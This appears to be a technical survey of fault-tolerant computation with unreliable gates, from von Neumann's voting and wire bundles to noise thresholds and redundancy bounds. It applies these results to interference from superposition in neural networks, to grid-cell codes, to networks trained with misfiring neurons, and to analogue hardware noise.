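# Reliable computation from noisy components, and what it implies for interpreting neural networks

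## Noise, redundancy and interference: the background

The theory of reliable computation studies how a machine can give correct answers when its parts sometimes fail. It dates from the middle of the twentieth century, when engineers first built computers large enough for one bad component to spoil a long calculation. A similar problem can arise in artificial neural networks, even though the digital hardware they run on seldom fails. A network that stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions recovers each property with a small error, and these errors could build up over many layers, as faults do in an unreliable machine.

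### Gates, codes and majority votes

A logic gate takes one or more bits and outputs a single bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit feeds the outputs of some gates into others, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute any function of bits.

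In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) analyzed a memory cell that keeps one bit by feeding its output back into its input. If every step goes wrong with a small probability ε, the bit is still right after s cycles with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε at 1%, that probability is 57% after 100 cycles, hardly better than a coin toss.

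The simplest remedy is the repetition code, which keeps three copies of the bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy is independently wrong with probability p, the vote fails only when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1% this is about 0.03%. The gain depends on independence, because voting can't correct an error that flips all three copies together.

A codeword is a pattern that stands for one item in a code. The three-copy code has two codewords, 000 and 111, so a string such as 010 must be a damaged version of one of them. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. A code's minimum distance is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords, which is 3 for the three-copy code. If the minimum distance is D, a decoder that picks the nearest codeword corrects up to (D − 1)/2 errors, rounded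 down. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) was motivated by large computing machines that had to perform a great many operations without a single mistake. One of Hamming's codes uses seven bits to carry four bits of data and corrects any single error, while three-fold repetition would need twelve bits to carry the same data.

All this assumes that the vote itself works. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, call the distinction between error correction and fault tolerance vital. Error correction uses noiseless gates to repair a damaged state, while in fault tolerance all the gates are faulty, including those that do the repairing. Fault tolerance is much harder to achieve. A circuit whose output comes from a single gate can never be more reliable than that gate. Von Neumann got around this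 by carrying each bit on a large bundle of lines, with restoring stages between the computing stages.

### Layers, features and superposition

Neural networks compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of bits. A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each entry, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the output is a neuron, and the vector of outputs is the layer's activation. A stack of such fully connected layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

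Most language models are transformers, which contain attention blocks and MLP blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions in a text. Each block of either kind reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treated the residual stream as the channel through which layers communicate. *Talking Heads* traced one such exchange in two language models, where earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them.

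A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". On the common linear picture, each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value fᵢ of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions but can fit far more that are *nearly* perpendicular. For a fixed tolerance, their number grows exponentially with d. Superposition means using these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions.

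The idea had precursors in neuroscience and in the mathematics of compressed sensing, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed the current version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. In one case, they compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU on its output did the same when most features were active at once. As the features became sparse (each was zero on most inputs), this network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

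A later layer recovers a feature with a read-off, a weighted sum of the activations that estimates the feature's value. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a read-off into three terms. The first is the signal from the feature itself. The second is cross-talk from other active features whose directions overlap with the read-off's weights. The third is a residual for random noise and anything else the model leaves out. In this literature, "interference" mostly means the cross-talk term.

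In an example from the same survey, three features lie in a plane with their directions 120° apart. If only the first is active, with value 1, the three read-offs are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU removes the two negative errors, so recovery is exact. But if all three are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active. Superposition relies on such collisions being rare.

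A network computes with features as well as storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, noted that earlier work had focused on how features are represented, and studied how a network can carry out logic on them. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons, with the results again stored in superposition. The network must then be able to read each feature with some precision. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, require every read-off to lie within a fixed error ε of the true value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. They do so because a weaker condition, which only requires present and absent to fall on different sides of a boundary, can leave a gap too narrow for the next layer to use.

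### How large is the interference?

Suppose a layer has d = 1,024 dimensions and represents a million features, of which k = 16 are active with value 1 on a given input. Each feature is written and read along the same random direction of length 1. The overlap (dot product) between two such directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, here 1/32.

The read-off of an absent feature ought to be 0. It is in fact the sum of 16 overlaps, one for each active feature. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the sum grows with √k instead of k, and the interference has a typical size of

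√(k/d) = √(16/1,024) = 0.125.

An error of an eighth looks harmless when the values to be told apart are 0 and 1. The trouble comes from the number of absent features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derived the exact distribution for a nearly identical set-up, in which the directions have random Gaussian entries and lengths only close to 1. Once the activation is given, the read-offs of absent features are independent draws from a bell curve, with a width of about √(k/d). The largest of n such draws is about √(2 ln n) widths above zero. For a million absent features that gives 0.125 × √(2 ln 10⁶) ≈ 0.66. (The formula is a limit for large n and runs a little high; a finite-size version gives about 0.59.)

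At a cut-off of 0.5, some absent features look present. The cut-off is four standard deviations above the mean, and about 32 in a million draws from a normal distribution exceed it, so the layer would produce roughly twice as many false positives as true ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 reduces the expected number of false positives to about 0.1 per input, but the layer then misses a true feature on about one input in thirty.

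We can use the same numbers to see why a linear network gains nothing from superposition. If it passes on all million read-offs unchanged, the squared errors add up to about 1,000,000 × 0.125² ≈ 15,600, whereas reporting every feature as absent would give a total of only 16. Shrinking all the read-offs towards zero reduces the error from interference but shrinks the true signals by the same factor. If every read-off above the 0.65 cut-off is instead replaced by 1 and every other by 0, the expected total squared error is about 0.13.

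### Why depth matters

These errors are tolerable in a single layer, but the next layer computes from values that are already slightly wrong, and its own results overlap too. Suppose 25 layers each add an independent error of typical size 0.125 to every read-off and nothing removes it. Independent errors combine as the square root of their number, so the total error has a typical size of √25 × 0.125 ≈ 0.63. A cut-off of 0.5 is then less than one typical error above zero, and about 212,000 of the million absent features look present. Moving the cut-off no longer helps, because the typical error is now more than half the gap between 0 and 1.

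Assuming that the errors are independent is fairly optimistic. If all 25 errors pushed a read-off the same way, they would add up to about 3.1. If each layer magnified the error it inherited by a tenth, the first layer's error alone would grow to about 1.2 by the end. Hänni and colleagues warn that simply stacking their layers risks this kind of exponential growth, and they insert error-correction layers to prevent it.

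The post *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which studies many small networks packed into a larger one, separates the error caused by overlapping storage from the error passed on by earlier layers. In its construction, the inherited error first appears in the second layer and is the largest of all the errors. A toy model with one computing layer has no inherited error to correct, so anyone who finds no error correction in such a model has learned little about deep networks.

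What kind of layer could remove the error? A linear layer that treats all features alike cannot. If it doubles a true value of 1 it also doubles an error of 0.125, and their ratio stays where it was. A nonlinear function can treat small and large values differently. Two ReLUs are enough for one feature:

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

This function sends everything below 0.25 to exactly 0 and everything above 0.75 to exactly 1, and it pushes values in between away from 0.5. An input of 0.4 becomes 0.3, then 0.1 on a second pass and 0 on a third. In the example, one pass after the first layer would reset about 98% of the absent features to zero before the second layer added anything. The majority vote formula, 3p² − 2p³, also pushes values below one half towards 0 and values above it towards 1.

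Correcting a million features with two ReLUs each would take two million neurons, and a layer that wide would not need superposition. In a correcting layer of realistic width, each neuron has to clean up many features, so the layer's output contains new interference. This is closer to fault tolerance than to plain error correction, because the correction itself adds errors.

### Noise and interference

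The comparison with faulty gates is limited because the errors have different sources. Noise is random and differs from run to run. A gate that fails once in a hundred times will probably work on the next attempt, so running the calculation three times and taking a majority vote is sensible. The input and the weights determine interference, so the same text sent through the same network produces the same errors every time, and a vote over repeated runs returns the same wrong answer. Papers on neural networks still often call interference "noise" because it looks random across many inputs.

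The classical results on faulty gates assume that failures are independent or nearly so, but errors caused by interference need not be. Li and colleagues studied a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m stored features. Each read-off feeds many AND gates, so one bad read-off can make many outputs wrong at once. The required width therefore depends on how reliability is defined. With few active features and the cut-off midway between the two cases, driving the *average* number of wrong outputs to zero takes about 16k ln m dimensions, while getting every output right on nearly all draws takes about half that. The difference comes from rare draws with very many errors, which raise the average.

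If the active features fully determine an error, a later layer could in principle compute the error and subtract it, which is impossible with a random fault. Redundancy can also work if the copies of a feature sit on different sets of neurons, because each copy then overlaps with different features and picks up different errors.

This raises three questions. The first is whether a network can suppress its own interference at all when it has fewer neurons than features, which is a matter for mathematical proof. The second is whether trained networks do so. Training rewards low loss, and a network might achieve that by tolerating the errors, or by keeping its chains of computation short enough that the errors never build up. The third is how to tell from the outside whether a network suppresses interference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim,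 2026) starts from the theoretical prediction that a network computing in superposition should damp disturbances in generic directions while still responding to disturbances along its features. This is hard to test because no one has a list of the true features of any large language model.

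## What is proved about circuits with faulty gates

In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann showed that unreliable parts can correct one another's errors if the faults are random and each part is reliable enough. Later theorists worked out how often a gate may fail, how much deeper a reliable circuit must be and how many extra gates it needs. A neural network with interference meets only some of the assumptions behind these results, and several of the results fail without them.

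In the standard model, each gate fails independently with the same probability ε, and a failing gate outputs the opposite of the correct bit. A circuit computes a function reliably if, on every input, its output is wrong with probability at most δ, where δ is a constant below one half.

### A vote among three copies

Von Neumann began by building three copies of a circuit, giving them the same input and passing their outputs to a gate that takes the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. As in the repetition code, at least two of them are then wrong with probability Θ = 3η² − 2η³. The voting gate is faulty too, so there are two ways to get a wrong result. Either the copies outvote the truth and the gate works, with probability (1 − ε)Θ, or the copies vote correctly and the gate fails, with probability ε(1 − Θ). The sum is

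η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The effect of many rounds is easier to see if we write η = ½ − x, so that x is the advantage over a coin toss. The recursion becomes

x′ = (1 − 2ε)(1.5x − 2x³).

One fixed point is x = 0, where the output is worthless. Dividing by x gives the other two, which in terms of η are

η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

For ε above 1/6, the number under the root is negative, so these fixed points do not exist. The same limit appears near x = 0, where each round multiplies the advantage by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 only if ε is below 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, any advantage shrinks toward zero over repeated rounds. If ε is smaller, even a slight advantage grows until the error rate reaches the lower fixed point, which is about ε + 3ε² for small ε.

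| Rounds of voting | Error rate with ε = 0.05 | Error rate with ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.423 |
| 20 | 0.059 | 0.474 |

With the better gates, voting reduces the copies' error rate from 30% until it settles at 5.9%, slightly above the failure rate of a single gate. Voting with the worse gates makes even inputs that were 90% reliable unreliable.

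Voting only preserves a bit, but a circuit also has to compute. When a majority gate is used to compute, its correct inputs may be 1, 1 and 0, and one wrong input can then change the result. Von Neumann could guarantee only an error rate of ε + 3η for this step, which is larger than η. He therefore put a vote on every input of every computing gate and required the two steps together to bring the error rate back to η. This works only for ε below 0.0073. It is also impractical, because each level of the circuit triples everything before it, so a calculation 160 levels deep would need about 3¹⁶⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates.

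### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second design, which he called multiplexing, avoids this growth. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same bit. A bundle represents 1 if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its wires are on, and 0 if at most a fraction Δ are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each gate becomes a row of N gates, and each gate in the row takes one wire from every incoming bundle.

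This computing stage tends to add up the errors of its inputs, so a restoring stage follows it. The restoring stage splits the wires, shuffles the copies and feeds them to another row of gates. With majority gates, a bundle in which 10% of the wires are wrong comes out with about 2.8% wrong, if the restoring gates work correctly. The shuffle is necessary because copies of the same wire share its error, so a vote among them would not correct it.

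Von Neumann calculated his figures for NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. A NAND gate inverts its input, so restoration takes two rows. He set Δ at 7% and ε at 0.5%. Suppose two incoming bundles should both represent 1 and each has 7% of its wires wrong. His formulas for very large bundles give 13.9% wrong wires after the computing row, 2.4% after the first restoring row and 5.2% after the second, which is 1.8 percentage points below the 7% limit.

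In a finite bundle, chance fluctuations can exceed that margin. Their size shrinks as 1/√N, so the probability of a malfunction falls roughly exponentially with N. It is about 3% for 1,000 wires, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20,000. These figures are an editor's recalculation from von Neumann's formula; his table gives slightly lower probabilities. If ε is 1.07% or more, no bundle is large enough.

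Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds. Running for eight hours between errors means 1.4 × 10¹³ tube operations per error, which requires bundles of 14,000 wires. For the human nervous system, he assumed 10¹³ components, ten operations per second and one serious error in 10,000 years, and calculated that bundles of 28,000 wires would be needed. The second requirement is about two trillion times stricter but only doubles the bundle size. But even in the computer, three rows of 14,000 gates would have to replace each vacuum tube. He judged this impractical for the technology of the time, though not necessarily for neurons.

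### How much noise is too much?

The 1/6 limit comes from one scheme, and a different arrangement of gates might tolerate a higher ε. Pippenger's *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (1988) proved a limit that holds for every formula, meaning a circuit in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. Formulas built from k-input gates can compute arbitrarily complex functions reliably only if ε is below (k − 1)/2k, which is always less than one half and is 1/3 for three-input gates. Tomás Feder later extended the result to circuits that reuse intermediate results.

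The proof bounds the mutual information between an input bit and the output, which measures, in bits, how much one reveals about the other. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, found the exact rate at which noise destroys this information. A gate with failure rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that its correct output would carry about an earlier bit. At ε = 0.05 this fraction is 81%, so a chain of ten gates preserves at most 12% of a bit. At ε = 1/6, ten gates preserve at most 0.03%.

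A circuit can compensate by sending the bit along several paths. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, rederives the resulting bound. The information that reaches the output is at most the sum of (1 − 2ε)^(2L) over all paths from the input bit, where L is the number of gates on a path. Each extra level of gates multiplies the number of possible paths by at most k and the contribution of each path by (1 − 2ε)². Greater depth can therefore help only if

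k(1 − 2ε)² > 1, or equivalently ε < ½ − 1/(2√k).

The limit on the gate failure rate is 14.6% for two-input gates and 21.1% for three-input gates. Above it, Sun's version of the theorem implies that any circuit for a function of 1,000 relevant inputs must be wrong at least 48% of the time on some input. Below it, reliable computation may be possible, but it takes longer. For functions of very many inputs, circuits of three-input gates that fail 5% of the time need at least 24% more depth than the minimum for perfect gates. At a 15% failure rate, they need at least nearly three times that minimum.

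For formulas of three-input gates, the exact limit is von Neumann's 1/6. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, reduced the problem to preserving one bit through many noisy gates. The last L − 1 levels of a formula can take at most 3^(L−1) inputs, so if the function depends on more inputs than that, at least one of them must pass through L or more gates. Hajek and Weller then proved that when ε is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves such a bit better than a majority gate does, and the recursion shows that majority gates lose the bit.

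Their construction for ε below 1/6 requires every gate to fail with probability exactly ε. If ε is only an upper bound on the failure rate, the constructions they knew of worked up to about 0.084. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact noise limit for formulas built from k-input gates, for any odd k. For five-input gates, it is 23.3%. For formulas with two-input gates, Unger, in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, found a limit of about 8.86% and conjectured that it also holds for circuits. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) still describes formulas as much better understood than general circuits, for which it gives an upper bound of ½ − 1/(2√k) on tolerable noise. For three-input gates, this leaves open whether circuits can compute reliably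 at noise levels between 16.7% and 21.1%.

When gates are very reliable, a circuit doesn't need to correct errors after every computing step. One round of voting roughly squares the error rate, so Pippenger let errors build up from about ε to about √ε before correcting them. According to Hajek and Weller, about 31% of the layers would then do correction when ε = 0.001. At the time, the known lower bound on this share was only 0.2%.

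### The price in gates

The probability that a bundle malfunctions falls exponentially with its size, so the size needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of operations. A circuit of L perfect gates can therefore be replaced by one of roughly L log L faulty gates. Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov proved in 1977 that this many gates is enough for every function if the gates' failure probability ε is small enough.

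In the same year, Dobrushin and Ortyukov argued that some functions need the extra logarithmic factor, but their proof had gaps. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, gave a correct proof for parity, the function that reports whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Both proofs treat part of each gate's failure rate as noise on its input wires. Suppose each wire is wrong 1% of the time and the circuit reads each of a million input bits on three wires. On average, one input bit is then wrong on all three wires, and a single wrong bit reverses the parity. The number of wires per input therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

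Gács and Gál generalized the argument in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (1994). A function has sensitivity s if, on some input, there are s bits that each change the output when flipped alone. They showed that any function with sensitivity s needs on the order of s log s faulty gates. Parity of n bits has sensitivity n, so it needs on the order of n log n faulty gates, while about n perfect gates are enough. But most functions need far more gates than parity even when the gates are perfect. Pippenger proved that almost all functions need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are faulty, as Gál reports in *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*.

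### Computing on encoded data

Repetition is an inefficient code, but it is unusually convenient for computing. If three wires carry a and three carry b, then three copies of any gate produce three copies of the right answer. More compact codes lack this property. For example, in the code whose codewords are the three-bit strings with an even number of 1s, the bitwise XOR of 011 and 101 is 110, which is another codeword, but their bitwise AND is 001, which is not. A nonlinear operation such as AND therefore needs a different method from applying the gate bit by bit.

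Storage is the easier problem, since it requires no operations on the data. Michael Taylor, in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), used low-density parity-check codes, in which each check involves only a few bits, so a faulty check can do only limited damage. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) reports that Taylor's memory holds K bits with a number of components proportional to K, whereas von Neumann's bundles would need more by a logarithmic factor. Kuznetsov later extended the storage time from a polynomial to an exponential function of the memory's size. In 1996 Daniel Spielman applied the approach to parallel computation. His machines take codewords as input, compute on encoded data and return codewords, with an overhead in processors and time that is a power of a logarithm.

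Gács studied reliable computation without long or elaborate wiring. His machine is a line of identical cells that each read only their immediate neighbors, and every cell can fail at every step. A majority vote among neighbors corrects a single wrong cell but not an island of several, because the local majority at the island's edge is still wrong. Gács's solution is a hierarchy in which blocks of cells simulate larger, more reliable cells, which then form still larger blocks. The overhead in space and time is again a power of a logarithm. A neural layer does not have this problem with islands, because its neurons can usually read every dimension of their input.

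According to *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays* (Gács, 1989), a reliable machine generally has to break its task into pieces and repeatedly decode, compute and encode. A layer that computes in superposition similarly reads features off, applies a nonlinear function and writes the results back along overlapping directions.

Superposition also resembles a compact code more than a bundle. In the earlier example, a layer of 1,024 dimensions stores a million possible features, of which 16 are active. There are about 2²⁷⁵ ways to choose those 16, so the pattern of active features carries about 275 bits, or roughly a quarter of a bit per dimension. The layer is redundant even though it has many more features than dimensions, because most combinations of features never occur.

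### Do the theorems apply to interference?

Voting depends heavily on errors being independent. With independent errors, the three-copy vote reduced an error rate of 1% to 0.03%. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of the errors and flips all three copies together, the vote's error rate rises to about 0.12%. If errors always come in pairs, the vote is wrong 1.5% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. Interference can easily produce such patterns. Von Neumann saw a related danger in circuits with feedback, where errors can persist by returning to the same gates unless something shuffles the wires. In a neural network, the weights would have to provide this shuffling by making features overlap differently from one layer to the next.

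"Reliable" also means something different for a fixed neural network. A noisy circuit is reliable if, on every input, it gives the right answer with high probability. A fixed network makes the same errors every time it is given the same inputs, so a guarantee must cover either all allowed inputs or most inputs drawn from some distribution, and theorems about random faults establish neither.

Some results need less than independence. Gács requires only that, for any m chosen places and times, the probability of errors at all of them is at most p^m. Interference could satisfy a similar condition across random inputs, but someone would have to prove it for the network in question. Results about worst-case faults apply more directly to interference. If the decoder works, the number of errors a code can correct depends only on its minimum distance, not on what caused them. Tolerating worst-case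 errors in a circuit is harder. Gál lets an adversary choose a small fraction of the gates at every level to fail, but protects the last few levels and allows wrong answers on some inputs near the boundary between the function's two values. Under these conditions, circuits of linear size can compute any function that depends only on the number of 1s in its input.

Kalai, Lewko and Rao (2012), in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, consider faults in which a gate outputs one of its own inputs. They turn a balanced formula of depth d into one of depth 4d + 10e that still computes correctly with up to e faulty AND gates and e faulty OR gates on every path. The theorem doesn't assume that faults are random, but it doesn't cover interference in a neural network, because interference can push a read-off to a value that none of its inputs had.

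The fault rate also differs. Von Neumann called a constant ε unrealistic, because a real component's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. For interference, the rate depends on the width of the layer and the number of active features. Doubling the example layer's width to 2,048 dimensions reduces the expected number of false positives at a cut-off of 0.5 from 32 to 0.008. Raising the number of active features from 16 to 64 at the original width increases it to about 23,000. The figure of 1/6 therefore sets no limit for neural networks, since a designer can lower the error rate by widening the layer or storing fewer features.

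The bounds on information loss do not carry over either. The factor (1 − 2ε)² comes from fresh randomness at every gate, whereas a deterministic layer loses no information if different inputs always produce different activations, however inaccurate the individual read-offs are. The condition k(1 − 2ε)² > 1 and the depth bounds are therefore only analogies, and so is the s log s lower bound, whose proof relies on independently noisy wires. A logarithm does reappear in the width of about 16k ln m that Li and colleagues derived, where k is now the number of active features out of m. It appears for a similar reason, which is that each error is exponentially unlikely but could occur in very many places.

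A noisy communication channel can carry some information at any error rate below one half. Computation has a stricter limit because, as Pippenger explained, faulty gates must also do the encoding and decoding. A correcting layer in a neural network likewise adds interference of its own, so the logic of von Neumann's recursion still applies, though not its numbers. Suppose each correcting layer halves the errors it receives and adds at most 0.05 of its own. Errors that start below 0.10 then never exceed 0.10, after any number of layers. If each layer instead passes on old errors at full size, they can grow with every layer. If each layer adds little error, the network may be able to compute for several layers between corrections, as a circuit of very reliable gates can.

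The theorems concern signals with two values, but a feature in a neural network may have any strength. Von Neumann considered representing a number between 0 and 1 by the fraction of active wires in a bundle. With 20,000 wires, each operation adds an error of about 1%, and after a moderate number of operations the levels look largely random. He proposed a restoring stage with several stable levels, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This stage rounds each value to the nearest level, so finer differences are lost.

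A network that uses graded features faces the same tradeoff. It can remove false positives by setting small read-offs to zero and leaving large ones unchanged, but this does not correct errors in the strength of the features that are present. Correcting those errors would require stable levels for the strengths to return to, and the network would then lose any finer differences in strength.

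## Networks whose neurons are noisy: proofs and experiments

The theorems on faulty gates concern signals with two values, but a neuron's output can be any number, which makes random noise harder to remove. The chance that a majority vote among copies of a bit is wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. But if each copy of a number carries independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, averaging N copies only reduces the noise to σ/√N, so a hundredfold reduction takes 10,000 copies. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore used a code that neuroscientists have observed in mammalian brains.

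In the noise model, each neuron adds independent Gaussian noise to its output, and each connection into a neuron fails with probability p and then transmits 0. Repetition can handle the failures if there is no Gaussian noise, but Gaussian noise requires a stronger code. For neurons that output 0 with probability p, the repetition scheme makes three copies of each neuron and takes the median of their outputs, because the outputs are numbers and may have no majority. Computing the median takes four ReLUs, which can also fail. In simulations, repeating this process made a neuron as reliable as desired if p was below about 3.72%.

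### Storing a number as remainders

Grid cells, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Different groups of cells have different spacings. One group gives only the remainder when the animal's position is divided by that group's spacing, but several groups together can determine the position.

With spacings (or moduli) of 3, 5 and 7, for example, the number 52 has remainders 1, 2 and 3, and no other number from 0 to 104 has the same three remainders. The code divides each remainder by its modulus to get a phase between 0 and 1, like the position of a clock hand, so the phases of 52 are 1/3, 2/5 and 3/7.

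To leave room for correcting errors, the code uses only a few of the possible numbers. Suppose the allowed values are 0, 52 and 104. The decoder gives each allowed value x the score

Σⱼ cos[2π(x/λⱼ − φⱼ)],

where λⱼ is a modulus and φⱼ is the phase that arrived. A perfect match contributes 1, and a phase that is half a turn off contributes −1. If the phases of 52 arrive with errors of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, the scores of 0, 52 and 104 are −2.2, 2.4 and −1.4. The decoder still picks 52, and an encoder then writes out fresh phases. Both are small neural networks whose own neurons are noisy too.

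With M moduli, the score of the correct value grows in proportion to M, while the scores of wrong values fluctuate around zero with a size of about √M. Noise shrinks the correct score by a constant factor, so enough moduli will always separate it from the rest. For a failure probability of ε, the number needed is about

M ≈ e^(aσ²) (1 + 2σ²) ln(1/ε).

Because of the logarithm, very low failure rates require little extra redundancy, as with von Neumann's bundles. The dependence on σ is much worse. The constant a is at least 4π² ≈ 39, so at σ = 0.5 the first factor alone is at least 19,000. The mammalian brain has only about ten moduli, but it repeats each one 1,000 to 10,000 times. Averaging over R copies replaces σ² with σ²/R, and with 3,000 copies the factor is close to 1. Repetition alone cannot remove the noise, but it reduces the noise enough for a few moduli to correct what remains.

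### Logic on top of the code

Remainders can be added without decoding them. Doubling 52 gives 104, and doubling its remainders 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, 4 and 6, which are the remainders of 104. If 0 stands for "false" and 52 for "true", adding the remainders for two bits gives the codeword for 0, 52 or 104, depending on how many bits are true. The decoder identifies the sum, and the encoder outputs the codeword for the answer. The answer is 52 for AND only if the sum is 104, for OR if the sum is 52 or 104, and for XOR only if the sum is 52.

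This avoids the problem that the bitwise AND of two codewords in a compact code is usually not a codeword. The linear step works directly on encoded data. The nonlinear step takes place between decoding and re-encoding, when a single neuron holds the result and a failed connection could destroy it. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore protect the neural gates with an outer repetition code like those used for ordinary faulty gates.

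If a neuron can have any number of connections, adding moduli overcomes any amount of Gaussian noise. When the number of connections per neuron has a fixed limit, however, each neural gate has a minimum failure rate, and the outer code works only if this rate is below a sharp threshold of about 8.9%, the limit for formulas of two-input gates. Below the threshold, on the order of N log(N/ε) noisy neurons can simulate N perfect gates with a total failure probability of ε.

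With 10 moduli and 3,000 copies of each, the fault-tolerant region extends to a σ of about 1.4 and a failure rate of about 70%. Estimates for biological neurons are a σ of about 0.5 and a failure rate of about 50%. The network can tolerate far more failures than the median scheme, which stops at 3.72%, because a failed connection transmits 0 rather than an arbitrary wrong value. At a 70% failure rate, about 900 of the 3,000 copies get through, give or take 3%, and dividing by the expected fraction that get through restores the average.

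These figures are lower bounds, since a better design might tolerate more noise. Zlokapa and colleagues leave open whether brains compute this way. The main obstacle to applying the design to networks in superposition is its size. Ten moduli with 3,000 copies each take 30,000 neurons to hold the phases of one value, whereas a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features.

### Training with misfiring neurons

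Zlokapa and colleagues designed their network by hand. Thirty years earlier, *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (Judd and Munro, 1992) had tested whether training alone can find a code. Exactly one input of each network was on at a time, and the network had to turn on the matching output. The hidden layer acted as a noisy channel, and its pattern of activity for each input was a codeword. During training, the sign of each hidden unit's output flipped with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.4. Training was otherwise standard and did not reward distance between codewords.

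For networks with 16 inputs and 30 hidden units, Judd and Munro averaged results over 100 training runs at each misfire rate. The average and minimum distances between codewords rose with the misfire rate. Above a rate of 0.25, the minimum distance lay between the Gilbert bound, a distance that some code is certain to reach, and the Elias bound, an upper limit. The usual formulas for long codes put these bounds at about 9 and 12 for 16 codewords of 30 bits. These formulas are only approximate for such a small code, and a known construction keeps all 16 codewords 16 bits apart, so training probably found good codes but not the best ones.

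The codes also made the networks more robust. Judd and Munro trained networks with 8 inputs and 30 hidden units at misfire rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 30%, then tested them at many rates. The networks trained at higher misfire rates performed better. Standard training, without misfires, did not spread the codewords optimally.

Two further experiments used errors that, like interference, depended on the input or affected several neurons at once. In one, hidden units misfired only when a particular input was on, and the codeword for that input moved farther from the others. In the other, up to two of six hidden units misfired at once. If any two units can fail, six units can safely carry only two codewords. But if at most one unit in each half can fail, the four codewords 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111 are all safe, because each half repeats one bit three times.

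A single layer of weights cannot decode this larger code. The patterns 100100 and 010010 must decode to 000000, while 110000 and 000110 must not. Each pair adds up to 110110, so no weighted sum with a cut-off can separate the first pair from the second. When Judd and Munro added a layer of two units after the noisy one, the network found the code and decoded it. The added units never misfired, so this was error correction, not fault tolerance. A network could exploit regularities in its interference in the same way, but it might need an extra nonlinear layer.

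### Noise in analogue hardware

Analogue chips and optical processors represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltage or light intensity, which always fluctuate. In *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) calculated how these fluctuations pass from layer to layer. Their model includes additive noise, whose size does not depend on the signal, and multiplicative noise, which grows with it. Either kind can be independent for each neuron or shared by a whole layer.

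A neuron with input weights wⱼ passes on independent additive noise with a variance proportional to Σwⱼ² and shared additive noise with a variance proportional to (Σwⱼ)². If it averages 200 inputs with weights of 1/200, the variance of the independent noise falls by a factor of 200, but that of the shared noise does not fall. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) concluded that averaging cannot reduce shared noise. But trained networks also have negative weights, and if a neuron's weights sum to zero, the shared noise cancels out.

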